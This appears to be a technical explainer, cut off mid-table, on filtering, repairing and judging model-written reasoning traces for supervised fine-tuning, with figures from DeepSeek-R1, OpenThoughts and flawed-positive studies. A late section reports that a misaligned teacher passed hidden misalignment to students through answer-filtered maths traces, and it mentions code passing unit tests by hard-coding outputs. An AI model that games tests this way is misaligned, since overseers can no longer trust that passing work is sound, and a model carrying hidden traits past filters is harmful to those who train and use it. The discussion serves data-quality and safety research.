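# Model-written reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning: filtering, repair and diversity

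## How model-written reasoning becomes training data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Pre-training alone seldom produces a model that works through hard problems reliably, so developers train it further. One of their main methods is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the tokens of given examples. For reasoning, each example pairs a question with a worked solution. A solution to a competition problem can run to thousands of tokens, and developers now want millions of solutions, so they usually have another model write them.

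A reasoning trace is the written steps a model produces between a question and its final answer. A trajectory is a trace that also records calls to tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, and their results. A teacher model writes the traces and a student model trains on them, though the two can be versions of the same model. SFT on traces very often prepares the student for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and learns from rewards for successful attempts. Developers call this preparatory SFT a cold start.

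Teacher models make mistakes that end up in the training data. A developer who finds a flawed trace can discard it or try to repair it, and it is not obvious which choice trains a better reasoning model.

### From a question to a training example

Take a small problem. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 59 pencils; how many remain? The answer is 25. The developer puts the question to the teacher four times, with some randomness in the sampling so that the attempts differ, and gets these traces:

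- Trace A: 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25.
- Trace B: 7 × 12 = 84. Taking away 60 leaves 24, and adding 1 back gives 25.
- Trace C: 7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 59 = 15.
- Trace D: 7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 59 = 25.

A program compares each final answer with 25. It passes A, B and D and rejects C. Both steps in trace D are wrong, but the errors cancel, so its final answer is correct. A trace with a correct final answer and at least one invalid step is called a flawed positive.

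Each surviving trace becomes a training example. The student processes the question and the trace token by token, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σ m_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the question, y_t is the token at position t of the example's target text, y_<t stands for all the target tokens before it, and p is the probability the student gives to y_t after that context. The sum runs over all positions t. The factor m_t is the loss mask: 1 for a token the student should learn to produce, 0 for a token that stays in the context but contributes nothing to the loss. Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, their account of a small model for India's engineering entrance exam, use the same sum without a mask and add it up over all examples.

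The term −log p is the token's surprisal. Suppose the student has reached "7 × 12 =" and gives "84" a probability of 0.9. That token adds about 0.1 to the loss, and training on it barely changes the student. If the probability is 0.05, the token adds about 3.0, and the update pushes the student strongly towards "84". The formula doesn't depend on whether the token is correct, so training on trace D pushes the student towards "82" in the same way.

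The mask matters most for trajectories. If the teacher had sent 7*12−59 to a calculator, the student would need to learn to write the call but not the reply, which a real calculator would supply. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, masks system messages, user turns and tool results. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in its SFT data, 27.0 billion (60.8%) count towards the loss. Mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8% of the samples but 49.1% of the trained tokens, because their traces are long.

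A mask can also keep a poor passage in the context without training the model to produce it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes this approach for multi-turn chat data. The developers left some weaker replies in the earlier turns and trained only on the last reply, so that the model would answer well even after an imperfect start.

### Rejection sampling and pass@k

Rejection sampling means drawing several traces per question and keeping only those that pass a check. The check usually compares final answers, which takes care because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Rastogi and colleagues first look for an exact match or algebraic equality, which the program SymPy can test, then compare multiple-choice labels, and finally ask a language model to judge the remaining answers.

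They sampled four traces for each of about 130,000 questions, using the model they later trained as the teacher.

| Correct traces out of 4 | Questions | Share of all correct traces | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 0% | RL only |
| 1 | 9,647 | 2.9% | SFT |
| 2 | 9,066 | 5.4% | SFT |
| 3 | 12,643 | 11.3% | SFT |
| 4 | 67,247 | 80.4% | SFT, a tenth of them |

Without adjustment, rejection sampling fills a data set with problems the teacher model already solves easily. In the data Rastogi and colleagues collected, nearly a quarter of the questions produced no traces to train on, while the questions that the teacher solved every time supplied 80% of the correct traces. They kept only a tenth of those traces.

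The share of questions for which at least one of several attempts succeeds has a name, pass@k: the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. The table gives a pass@4 of 76% and a pass@1 of 64%. Estimating pass@k from exactly k attempts is noisy, however. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

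pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong, so the fraction is the chance that a random selection of k contains no success. With 10 attempts, 3 of them correct, and k = 4, there are 210 possible selections, of which 35 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 35/210, or 0.83.

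Chen and colleagues show that putting an observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates, on average, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For an observed rate of 0.3 and four attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. The bias arises because (1 − p)ᵏ curves upwards, so an observed rate below the true one raises the failure term by more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it.

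Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Variety among attempts also helps more when k is large. For one mid-sized model, the best sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A student's pass@1 can therefore improve while its attempts grow more alike, and only pass@k at larger k would show the loss of variety.

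### Why a cold start comes before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no written solutions, only problems and a way to score attempts. But a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time. The arithmetic of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the RL method that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used, makes this plain. The model attempts one problem several times, 16 in their runs. Each attempt i earns a reward r_i, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training weights the attempt by its advantage

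A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so training shifts the model firmly towards the successful trace. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will produce a useful group about 1.6% of the time. At one success in twenty tries the figure is 56%. A cold start is meant to supply that kind of increase before the expensive RL begins.

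The cold start also sets the output format, which matters because a correct answer earns no reward if the checking program cannot find it. Before RL, Chang and colleagues want stable formats that a checker can parse, broad coverage of task types, and enough long-context and multi-turn ability that RL refines existing behaviour rather than teaching it from scratch. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), Meituan's LongCat team likewise designs its cold start to prioritise effective exploration during RL over immediate benchmark gains.

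A cold start is not strictly necessary. Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero by RL alone, directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model could already solve some of the problems, which gave RL successes to reinforce, and Guo and colleagues point out that its pre-training text contained a good deal of mathematical reasoning. In their early attempts with smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers got longer and more repetitive without getting better. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, did improve under pure RL, reaching 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary fine-tuned version. The starting model's existing ability seems to matter more than its size.

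R1-Zero had a different defect. Its traces were hard to read, and they sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through.

### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1-Zero and its successor R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* later published the work. The current use of "cold start" for reasoning models comes from the R1 recipe, which runs SFT and then RL, twice.

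For the cold start, Guo and colleagues gathered thousands of reasoning questions and had R1-Zero write several traces for each. They kept the traces with correct final answers and a readable format, using rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of these traces in a natural, first-person style. A language model then rewrote more, using those as examples, and annotators verified the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, translated traces into the language of the question. It also wrote the short solution that follows each trace, and was instructed to add no reasoning of its own.

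So repair has been part of the practice from the beginning, although in this case it only changed how the traces were presented. Traces with wrong answers never reached the rewriting stage. Guo and colleagues call the motive "primarily product-driven" because people find the rewritten traces easier to follow.

The scores at each stage show what the demonstrations improved and what they made worse. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

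| Checkpoint | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on the cold-start set | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus RL on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces brought the base model to 59.0% on AIME without any RL, 19 points below the model that wrote the traces. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the small size of the set. On some tests, even the finished R1 scored below R1-Zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and R1-Zero scored 75.8%. The rewriting may have contributed to this difference, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

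The second data set was far larger. Guo and colleagues sampled several answers per question from the checkpoint produced by the first RL stage and kept only the correct ones. When rules could not determine whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. The team also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the output was sometimes chaotic. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. Another 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many of these were reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens and the code examples about 7,400. Creating the SFT data took 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for R1-Zero and R1 together.

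These filters mainly check the answer and the layout. For questions with rule-checkable answers, the procedure would not have caught a tidy trace whose errors cancel out, like trace D.

Guo and colleagues then used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller students from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with SFT and no RL. On AIME 2024, the smallest scored 28.9% and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6%. For comparison, they trained a Qwen base model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no traces, and it reached 47.0%. For a model of modest size, learning from a strong teacher's traces worked much better than RL alone and took far less compute. This result was a major reason that trace collections became products in their own right.

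### How recipes differ in 2026

Training still puts imitation before reinforcement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, identifies this order in DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and describes frontier training as a loop in which each stage collects material for the next.

The SFT stage has grown. R1's second data set held about 4.3 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues used ten times as many, in 9.01 million examples, for a model with a sixth as many parameters as R1, and they describe SFT as "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". Their results support this for competition mathematics. After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2% for GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model. Subsequent RL on reasoning lowered the AIME score to 88.0% but raised the GPQA score from 68.2% to 73.5%.

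Developers also draw on more teachers than they did for R1, which learned mostly from its own earlier versions. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, two DeepSeek models wrote 3.7 million mathematics traces, about half of them with tool calls. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote 3.5 million programming traces, which the developers filtered by rejection sampling, and MiniMax and GLM models wrote search trajectories. Chang and colleagues assembled 17 public data sets rather than generating traces themselves, so they inherited whatever checks the original builders had applied.

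The RL half has changed more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains a separate specialist for each domain, first by fine-tuning and then by GRPO. It then combines the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the training signal at each token depends on the probability a teacher model assigns to it. This distillation entirely replaces the mixed-task RL stage in DeepSeek's earlier recipe. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar final stage with twelve specialists. *K2-Horizon* (2026) instead merges the weights of five domain experts. Their RL begins after mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that has already introduced tool use, so examples of good behaviour still come before RL, but earlier in the process.

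Some researchers question whether SFT is the right preparation for RL. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares SFT with on-policy distillation as a warm start for three models, using health questions scored with a rubric. The two methods reached similar scores before RL, but RL then improved the distilled models more, and training from the SFT models collapsed more often. The SFT models had also spread their probability over fewer possible next tokens. Health conversations are very different from mathematics, but the result is a reason not to judge a warm start by its score before RL.

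Small warm starts are also still in use. For *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, the developers built 2,200 task environments and had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each one eight times. They removed only trajectories with tool calls that the software could not parse. About 8,000 of the remaining 16,500 had completed the task.

### What a builder decides

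Anyone who assembles such data has to choose the questions, the teacher, the number of samples per question, the checks and the repairs. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, divide the work in much the same way and test the steps one at a time. The choices interact, since harder questions lower the teacher's yield, and drawing more samples per question can recover part of it but takes more compute. Checks range from the parsing test in *Tmax* to the test for GPU code in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which required candidate programs to compile and give numerically correct results, and kept only the fastest valid one.

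Whatever the checks, some traces will fail them, and then there are three things to do with a flawed trace.

The simplest option is to discard the failed trace. Without trace C, the pencil problem is still covered by traces A and B. But Rastogi and colleagues' teacher model never solved 31,470 of its questions, so discarding the failed traces removed those questions from SFT altogether, and they were the ones the model being trained most needed to learn.

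A builder can also keep a flawed trace. The *Tmax* set includes thousands of unsuccessful trajectories, in which many steps may still be sound. With a loss mask, the bad step can stay in the context while the student trains only on what follows. A builder can also make the error part of the question, as in some of the examples for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, where the student is given a faulty program with its error message and has to correct it.

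Repair means editing or partly regenerating a trace until it is fit for training. In trace C, a builder could replace "74" with "84", delete everything after it and have the teacher continue. Another option is answer-conditioned generation, used in the 2022 method STaR, in which the teacher is given the correct answer, or a hint drawn from it, and writes a trace that leads to it. Both methods can recover questions that rejection sampling loses. But a teacher given the answer 25 can also write something like trace D, which will pass a check on the final answer.

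## What goes wrong in generated reasoning

Trace D miscalculated 7 × 12 as 82 and still gave 25 as its final answer. Teacher models also skip steps, repeat themselves, and write answers in a form that the checking program cannot read. A careful reader can find all of these defects in the text, but a trace can also pass on traits of its teacher that no reader can see.

### Defects a reader can see

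The pencil problem is enough to show the visible kinds:

- Wrong step: 7 × 12 = 82, as in trace D.
- Missing step: Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each, then subtract the pencils handed out. This gives 25.
- Looping passage: 84 − 59 = 25. Let me check: 84 − 59 = 25. Let me check again: 84 − 59 = 25.
- Broken format: 7 × 12 = 84, less 59, leaves twenty-five (where the checking program looks for a number in a box).

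Errors in real traces can be hard to spot because the final answer may still be correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions to competition problems step by step. In one, a Qwen model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847, but both round down to 3, so its final answer was correct. In another, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven headed steps, including "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", without writing any formula or doing any calculation. It still gave the correct answer, 245, so a student model trained on that trace would learn to produce headings and an answer without the working.

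A loop may not affect correctness, but every repeated token counts towards the loss, so the student learns to repeat. A trace that writes 74 and then corrects it to 84 contains a false line, but its argument is sound. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, told their judge not to count corrected errors. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, are less lenient and suggest that a correct answer can count as flawed if it depends on a long run of corrections. How much self-correction is useful also depends on the student.

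A checker can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that a strict answer extractor had marked many correct answers to school arithmetic problems wrong because the number was in bold type. With a more tolerant extractor, the model scored 92.4% before fine-tuning and 92.6% after. The strict extractor would have shown a larger improvement, mostly due to layout. In a data pipeline, the same mistake discards sound traces.

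### How common flawed positives are

Ding and colleagues measured how often a correct answer rests on an invalid step. They sampled traces from three models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the traces with correct answers and classified 20–40% of them as flawed.

That figure depends on the judge's accuracy. On a benchmark of labelled solutions with correct answers, 85.1% of the traces Qwen3-32B flagged were actually flawed (its precision), and it flagged 90.8% of all the flawed traces (its recall). False flags and missed flaws nearly cancel in the overall rate. If the judge flags 30% of traces, the implied true rate is 30% × 0.851 / 0.908, or about 28%, provided it is as accurate on new traces as on the benchmark. Smaller judges tend to flag too many traces. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed traces,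 but only 69.4% of its flags were correct, and models like it often flagged trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

Ding and colleagues also checked 20 traces per benchmark by hand, from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RL. They found flaws in 4 of 20 on AIME 2024, where the judge's rate was 15.5%, and in 10 of 20 on GPQA Diamond, where it was 45.7%. With samples this small, 4 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The high rate on GPQA makes sense because its questions are multiple-choice, so a model can easily pick the right option through poor reasoning.

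The human labels from Mang and colleagues are stronger evidence. Their annotators read correct-answer traces from two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one rewarded in RL for correct answers and the other for sound reasoning. They judged 304 of the 859 traces (35%) flawed. The share was 38% for the model rewarded only for correct answers.

Flawed positives are much more common on harder problems. Annotators found flaws in 14% of the correct-answer traces on MATH500, the easiest of the four benchmarks, and in 53% on OlympiadBench. Ding and colleagues found the same pattern, as did Wang and colleagues. Thinning out easy questions, as Rastogi and colleagues did, should therefore also raise a data set's share of flawed positives.

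Mang and colleagues ran Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge on the same traces, which allows a direct comparison with people:

| | Gemini passed | Gemini flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Humans judged sound | 462 | 93 |
| Humans judged flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini's reported precision of 98.1% and recall of 83.2% are for identifying sound traces. For identifying flawed ones, the same counts give a precision of 76% and a recall of 97%. The claim that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations" is therefore too generous, since almost a quarter of its flags were wrong. On MATH500, it flagged 94 traces, and people agreed with fewer than half of those flags.

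This judge is strict but effective for building a training set. Of the traces it passed, 98% were sound, but it rejected one in six sound traces. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because the annotators could consult search engines and large models.

Published rates also depend on what counts as a flaw. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer, while Mang and colleagues count them as a separate category. Wang and colleagues sort flaws into jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. They found flawed positives in every model and sampling method they examined, but they don't report how often annotators agreed. Flawed positives remained even when they drew 256 attempts and chose the best with a reward model, which is a model trained to score solutions. A mathematics-specialised Qwen model with 1.5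 billion parameters had a lower flawed-positive rate on AIME problems than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone is a poor guide to choosing a teacher. Wang and colleagues also assembled 453 human-checked solutions to test automatic judges, and GPT-4o did poorly on them.

Flawed positives also inflate pass@k, because one lucky attempt among many is enough to count a problem as solved. For the answer-rewarded model that Mang and colleagues studied, pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 57.9% when only the final answer was checked and 26.7% when the reasoning also had to pass Gemini's check. Gemini's false alarms probably widen the gap somewhat, but pass@k by final answer clearly overstates how many problems a model can solve properly.

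### How a wrong route reaches the right answer

Mang and colleagues had Gemini draft categories of flaws from 680 traces written by the answer-rewarded model. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then revised the categories and applied them.

| Type | What happens | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | The trace uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
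| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method happens to give the right number | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | A few cases stand in for a proof | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | The correct result appears with no derivation | Confused algebra, then suddenly x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | An unproved simplification happens to hold | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
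| Irrelevant error | A mistake doesn't affect what the question asks | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These flaws differ in how much harm they could do as training examples. A student model that learns to divide by x without checking that x is nonzero will often still get the right answer, but one that learns to cancel digits in fractions will usually be wrong. A filter that treats every flaw alike would discard both traces, although adding a single line would repair the first.

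Miracle steps suggest that the model can sometimes produce the answer without first working it out. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model answer with no reasoning and collecting its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model's trace had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% for other flawed positives. The evidence is correlational, but the likely explanation is that the model had memorised some answers in pre-training. If so, these traces resemble answer-conditioned generation, with the answer coming from the model's memory instead of the prompt.

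Stronger teachers make fewer of these errors but still make some. Mang and colleagues tested leading 2025 models on 32 questions, chosen because every correct answer from their small model had been a flawed positive. Human annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates apply to deliberately difficult questions. Also, o4-mini often wrote so briefly that annotators struggled to tell whether it had skipped a step or just not written it down.

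### Better answers with worse reasoning

A wrong reasoning step often leads to a wrong answer in mathematics, but less often in medicine. Jiang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write traces for MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and kept those with correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these traces with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then compared the traces Qwen3-8B wrote for 1,273 test questions before and after fine-tuning.

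The main judge model, Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence. The error rates below exclude steps on which it abstained.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority vote over 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Errors, all steps | 30.6% | 50.3% |
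| Errors, all steps, when both models' answers were correct | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Errors, hypothesis-generating steps | 31.1% | 61.8% |
| Errors, hypothesis-generating steps, correct answer hidden from the judge | 33.2% | 43.3% |

The largest rise came in steps where the model proposes or weighs a possible diagnosis, but this rise may be overstated. A judge who knows the correct diagnosis may mark a reasonable alternative as an error merely because it was not the answer. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer, on a subset of 500 questions, the rise in these steps shrank to about 10 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.071). Hiding the answer had much less effect on the rise across all steps, which was still from 28.8% to 46.2%.

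The general decline is well supported, but the doubling in hypothesis steps is partly due to how the judge worked. Error rates were much lower with two other model judges, but still rose after training with both. A clinical expert who read 150 steps without knowing their source found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the fine-tuned model's and 2.4% of the teacher's.

A correct-answer filter misses this decline because it checks only one choice out of four on MedQA, while the trace makes many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and competing diagnoses. A trace can rule out a disease for a false reason and still reach the right answer if that disease was not the correct option. Fine-tuning also improved the answers without adding much knowledge. It turned 159 questions from wrong to right in the majority vote, and in 123 of these the correct option had already been the original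 model's second choice. A modest shift in votes was enough to correct those answers, and it didn't require the individual claims to be more accurate.

The teacher's traces had an error rate of only 17.3% by the main judge, so errors in the training data cannot explain most of the student's errors. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like a specialist without the knowledge to back up each claim. Traces from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, led to a smaller rise, to 41.1%. Using the student as the next teacher would make the problem worse, because its correct-answer traces would pass the filter with more than a third of their judged steps wrong.

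The effect was smaller in larger Qwen students, with rises of only 6 to 8 points at 14 and 32 billion parameters. On school science questions, where the explanation is short and closely tied to the answer, the error rate hardly changed. Mistral-7B, which was much weaker at the start, improved in both accuracy and reasoning, so fine-tuning on a teacher's traces doesn't always make reasoning worse. The risk is greatest when the student is good enough to imitate the teacher's style and checking the answer verifies little of what the trace asserts.

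### Traits that no reader can see

A trace can be correct at every step and still change the student in ways its builder didn't intend. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In their simplest experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. The student then chose cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

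Cloud and colleagues also ran a version with reasoning traces. They first fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which tends to make a model broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful or hostile replies to unrelated questions. This teacher then wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. They discarded the solutions with wrong answers and used a model judge to remove any that showed signs of misalignment. Students trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned replies to ordinary questions, while students trained on solutions from control teachers did not.

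The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, and it generally disappeared when Cloud and colleagues paired models with different bases. A short calculation shows why. Let both models start from the same parameters θ, and let the teacher's extra training move it by a small amount Δ. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so such a step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. This holds whatever the text is about, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be after thousands of steps, and it fails if the models start from different parameters.

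Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how general the effect is. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + (α/r)BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A. The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α scales its size. In their experiments with number lists and open-weight models, transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all of the weights.

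It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one experiment, the teacher favored wolves. The untrained student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After fine-tuning at rank 32, the rate was 50.4% with the same system prompt as in training and 12.9% with an empty one.

These results make accidental transmission less likely in large training runs that update every weight, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. Misalignment passed on through reasoning may also behave differently from a preference for wolves passed on through numbers.

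A recipe is exposed when its teacher and student share a base model. DeepSeek-R1's cold start used traces from R1-Zero, which came from the same base model, and Rastogi and colleagues trained a model on traces it had generated itself. The Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's data had different bases from R1.

A loss mask might offer some protection. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), cited by Nief and colleagues, masked the tokens where teacher and student would have made different predictions, and the effect disappeared. Masking those tokens loses nothing when the data is number lists, but in a reasoning trace they are often the tokens from which the student has most to learn.

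### What each kind of checker can detect

An answer match compares final answers, and a unit test runs a program on prepared inputs and compares the outputs. Model judges and people can read the trace itself.

| Defect | Answer match | Unit test | Model judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error that spoils the result | Yes | Yes, if a test covers it | Usually | Usually |
| Wrong step with a correct result | No | No | Often, with false alarms | Usually |
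| Missing step | No | No | Often, with false alarms | Usually |
| Loop | Only if no answer follows | Only if no program follows | Yes | Yes |
| Broken format | Only if it hides the answer | Only if the code won't run | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden trait | No | No | No | No |

Unit tests are stricter than an answer match because a program has to work on several inputs, but they don't check the reasoning that led to the program. Mang and colleagues note that code can also pass by hard-coding the expected outputs. Similarly, a tool-use run can end successfully even if it broke a rule along the way.

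Model judges are the only practical way to check millions of traces for wrong and missing steps. They work best when losing some sound traces is acceptable. Their false alarms matter most on easy problems, where real flaws are rare. Simple rules can catch loops and formatting errors with less compute, as DeepSeek's rules did for repetition and mixed languages.

Human judgment is still the standard for evaluating other checkers, but people are slow and cannot reliably judge every problem. Mang and colleagues discarded four problems that were too hard for their annotators or whose solutions they could not interpret with confidence.

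To find hidden traits, a builder has to examine the student rather than the traces. If the teacher and student share a base model, the behavioural tests should include the system prompt used in training, because Nief and colleagues' findings suggest that a trait can fail to appear under any other prompt.

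## Filtering traces by whether the answer is right

Most recipes still filter traces by checking the final answer. This keeps many traces with wrong steps and discards traces that go wrong only near the end. Since early 2025, several groups have trained student models on both kinds to measure how much the filter helps.

### How the checks work

Answer matching needs a reference answer and takes almost no computing, but it discards some sound traces because the program can't always extract or parse the final answer. When Guha and colleagues filtered a set of 114,000 examples with Math-Verify, a rule-based matching tool, instead of a model judge, only 83,000 remained. The student trained on those examples scored 55.0% on MATH500 with one answer extractor and 82.2% with Math-Verify. Answer matching also can't check proofs, so a dataset builder who requires every answer to match has to drop proof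 questions. Dropping them lowered a student's average score from 41.9 to 39.4, although most of that loss came from programming tests with noisy scores.

Unit tests for code take little compute to run, but someone has to write them. Guha and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each Python answer in a pool of 45,000 examples. They then trained one student on 16,000 examples from the filtered pool and another on 16,000 random ones. The student trained on filtered examples scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, against 38.5% for the other. Tests can reject correct programs if they are faulty, or pass incorrect ones if they have too few cases.

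A majority vote keeps the traces that share the most common answer, so it needs no reference answer. Three of the four pencil traces (A, B and D) end in 25, and the vote keeps those three. In the version that Guha and colleagues used for mathematics, GPT-4o-mini reads the last 1,000 characters of each of 16 solutions and lists those that share the most common answer. Generating the 16 solutions takes nearly all the compute. The vote fails when the teacher reaches one wrong answer more often than the right one, which is most likely on hard problems. If 30% of attempts are right and 40% make the same mistake, the vote keeps only wrong traces.

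A model judge can also assess each trace separately. Guha and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question and the response and asked whether the response was a correct solution, again without a reference. Traces in a sample of their final data average about 11,600 tokens, so judging 63,200 traces of that length requires processing about 730 million tokens. GPT-4o-mini was also much weaker at reasoning than the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and probably rejected some solutions it could not follow.

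Step-by-step scoring is the most detailed and most expensive check. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it to traces with wrong answers to find the parts worth learning from. A segmentation model first cuts the trace into steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labels each step, and a process reward model, trained to score individual steps, rates it between 0 and 1. A step counts as correct only if Claude labels it correct and its score is above 0.6.

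Under Claude's instructions, a step that builds on an error is wrong, but a step that fixes the error or starts a new approach is right. In trace C, both "7 × 12 = 74" and the subtraction after it would fail. If a later step had corrected 7 × 12 to 84, that step would pass. Yang and colleagues drew 32 attempts at each of 2,069 questions, which left 14,896 wrong-answer traces to score this way. Requiring two approvals lets fewer bad steps through but rejects more good ones.

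Checking the answer also doesn't show how the teacher produced the trace. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), showing the teacher the answer before it wrote the traces lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points, even though the traces ended in correct answers. Yang and colleagues excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions to avoid flawed positives.

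### What OpenThoughts found

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for OpenThoughts, a project to build open data sets for reasoning. In a typical run they changed one step of the pipeline, produced 31,600 examples in mathematics, code or science, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They averaged the fine-tuned model's scores over eight benchmarks covering all three subjects. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher model except in experiments that compared teachers.

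One test of answer filters began with 63,200 generated answers per subject. Each filter was applied to these, and 31,600 of the answers that passed were sampled. One baseline was a random half of the answers, and another was all 63,200.

| Answer filter | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
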